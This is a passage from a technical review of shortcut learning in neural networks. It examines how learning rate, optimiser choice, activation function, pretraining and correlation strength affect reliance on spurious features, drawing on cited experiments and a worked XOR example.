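According to the formulas for the XOR example, if a large step raises the shortcut's confidence to 5, past its best value of 2.2, the minority pushes the weight on $x_3$ down about 16 times as hard as the majority pushes it up. But the total pull on the XOR weights falls from 0.18 to 0.11, so overshooting can't directly speed up learning of the core feature. It could help only by shrinking the shortcut, which could free neurons whose activation $x_3$ controls.

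Barsbey and colleagues' measurements fit this. They trained a ResNet-18 on coloured digits at a learning rate of 0.1. Nearly all neurons that responded mainly to the digit after about ten steps still did so at the end, but many of those that responded mainly to colour had changed. By contrast, spurious neurons stayed spurious in Qiu and colleagues' two-layer networks, but the learning rate there was only 0.0001. Shortcut neurons may therefore persist partly because the training steps are small.

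The results fit less well with Puli and colleagues' suspicion that large learning rates help by keeping the margins of the two groups similar. Barsbey and colleagues found that the groups' average losses differed more, in relative terms, at high learning rates than at low ones, on both the coloured digits and the digit pairs.

Tuning the batch size or momentum can improve accuracy, as a large learning rate does. On coloured digits with a ResNet-18, the best learning rate gave 92.2%, while tuning only the batch size gave 90.3% and tuning only the momentum gave 91.2%. Batch size and momentum also change how large or noisy the updates are, so they may work in a similar way.

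### How far the optimiser results agree

In all three lines of work, the optimiser can change which feature a network uses on identical data. They differ on whether removing simplicity bias is an improvement and on the mechanism. Adam and Muon change how fast the features grow relative to each other, and can do so even at λ = 0, as in the tests with the patch and the pixel. The explanation for the effect of large learning rates depends on minority examples that the network gets wrong, so it predicts no benefit at λ = 0.

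The learning-rate results also weaken some comparisons between SGD and Adam. For the images with a digit above a vehicle, Vasudeva and colleagues started SGD at a learning rate of 0.001, the low end of the range where Barsbey and colleagues' ResNet-18 did badly on similar images. That choice may explain part of Adam's lead there. The comparisons on Waterbirds, CelebA and the text datasets are fairer because Vasudeva and colleagues tuned both optimisers, and Adam's gains there were mostly modest.

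### Changing the activation function

The activation function also affects which feature gets the larger push. Replace the ReLU in the XOR example with the square, $\sigma(u) = u^2$. The initial pushes on a neuron's weights are then proportional to

$$w_1:\ -2a\,w_2, \qquad w_2:\ -2a\,w_1, \qquad w_3:\ 0,$$

and the noise weights get no push either. The XOR weights grow exponentially from the start, whatever λ is. The shortcut can't compete, because this network gives the same output for $x$ and $-x$, while $x_3$ changes sign. It can compute XOR exactly with two neurons, since $(x_1-x_2)^2 - (x_1+x_2)^2 = -4x_1x_2$.

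This extreme case depends on the network having no constant terms, but it shows that the preference for $x_3$ comes from gradient descent and the ReLU together, not from gradient descent alone.

Teney and colleagues' learned activation functions are a less drastic example of the same point. On standard image classification, however, their search ended close to the ReLU, so changing the activation function is not an obvious remedy for shortcuts in images.

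### Pretrained networks

Pretraining can teach a network the core feature in advance, so that the shortcut is no longer learned first. Qiu and colleagues trained ResNet50s on images that stacked trucks or cars with one of three shortcuts: the digits 0 and 1, the digits 7 and 9, or dresses and coats. Networks that started from random weights relied more on the simpler shortcuts. Networks pretrained on ImageNet relied little on any of them, even when the shortcut was very strongly correlated with the label.

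But pretrained networks still fail on other datasets. In Vasudeva and colleagues' runs with Adam, worst-group accuracy was 12 points below average accuracy on Waterbirds and 19 points below on CivilComments. Barsbey and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained Swin Transformer, a different type of image network, on CelebA, and its worst-group accuracy was 48.2% at the best learning rate.

The difference probably comes from what the networks learned in pretraining. ImageNet has many photographs of trucks and cars but no handwritten digits, so pretraining favours the core feature in the stacked images. For Waterbirds, pretraining has already given the network features for both birds and backgrounds. Training then resembles the two-number linear classifier, where a feature's size and its correlation with the label, rather than its simplicity, determine how fast its weight grows.

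The text results are harder to interpret. In MultiNLI, removing a negation word can change what a sentence means, as Qiu and colleagues point out, so the spurious feature overlaps with the core feature. BERT is also much smaller than current language models, which may behave differently.

### Varying the strength of the correlation

The reduction factor in the two-layer account implies that the core feature should take almost five times as long to learn at λ = 0.01 as at λ = 0.05. Vasudeva and colleagues trained randomly initialized networks at both values of λ on images of a digit above a vehicle. The table gives the networks' worst-group accuracy after last-layer retraining.

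| network and optimiser | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, SGD | 71.0% | 60.4% |
| ResNet-18, Adam | 84.7% | 71.4% |
| ResNet-34, SGD | 59.3% | 47.6% |
| ResNet-34, Adam | 82.7% | 69.1% |

Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points in every case. The account predicts a drop but not its size, because it describes training on fresh examples and these networks made up to 500 passes through a fixed set. With roughly 10,000 car and truck images available, the change also cut the number of minority images from about 500 to about 100, so the networks had fewer of them to learn from as well as a smaller share in each batch. Adding majority images while keeping the same 500 minority images would isolate the effect of the share.
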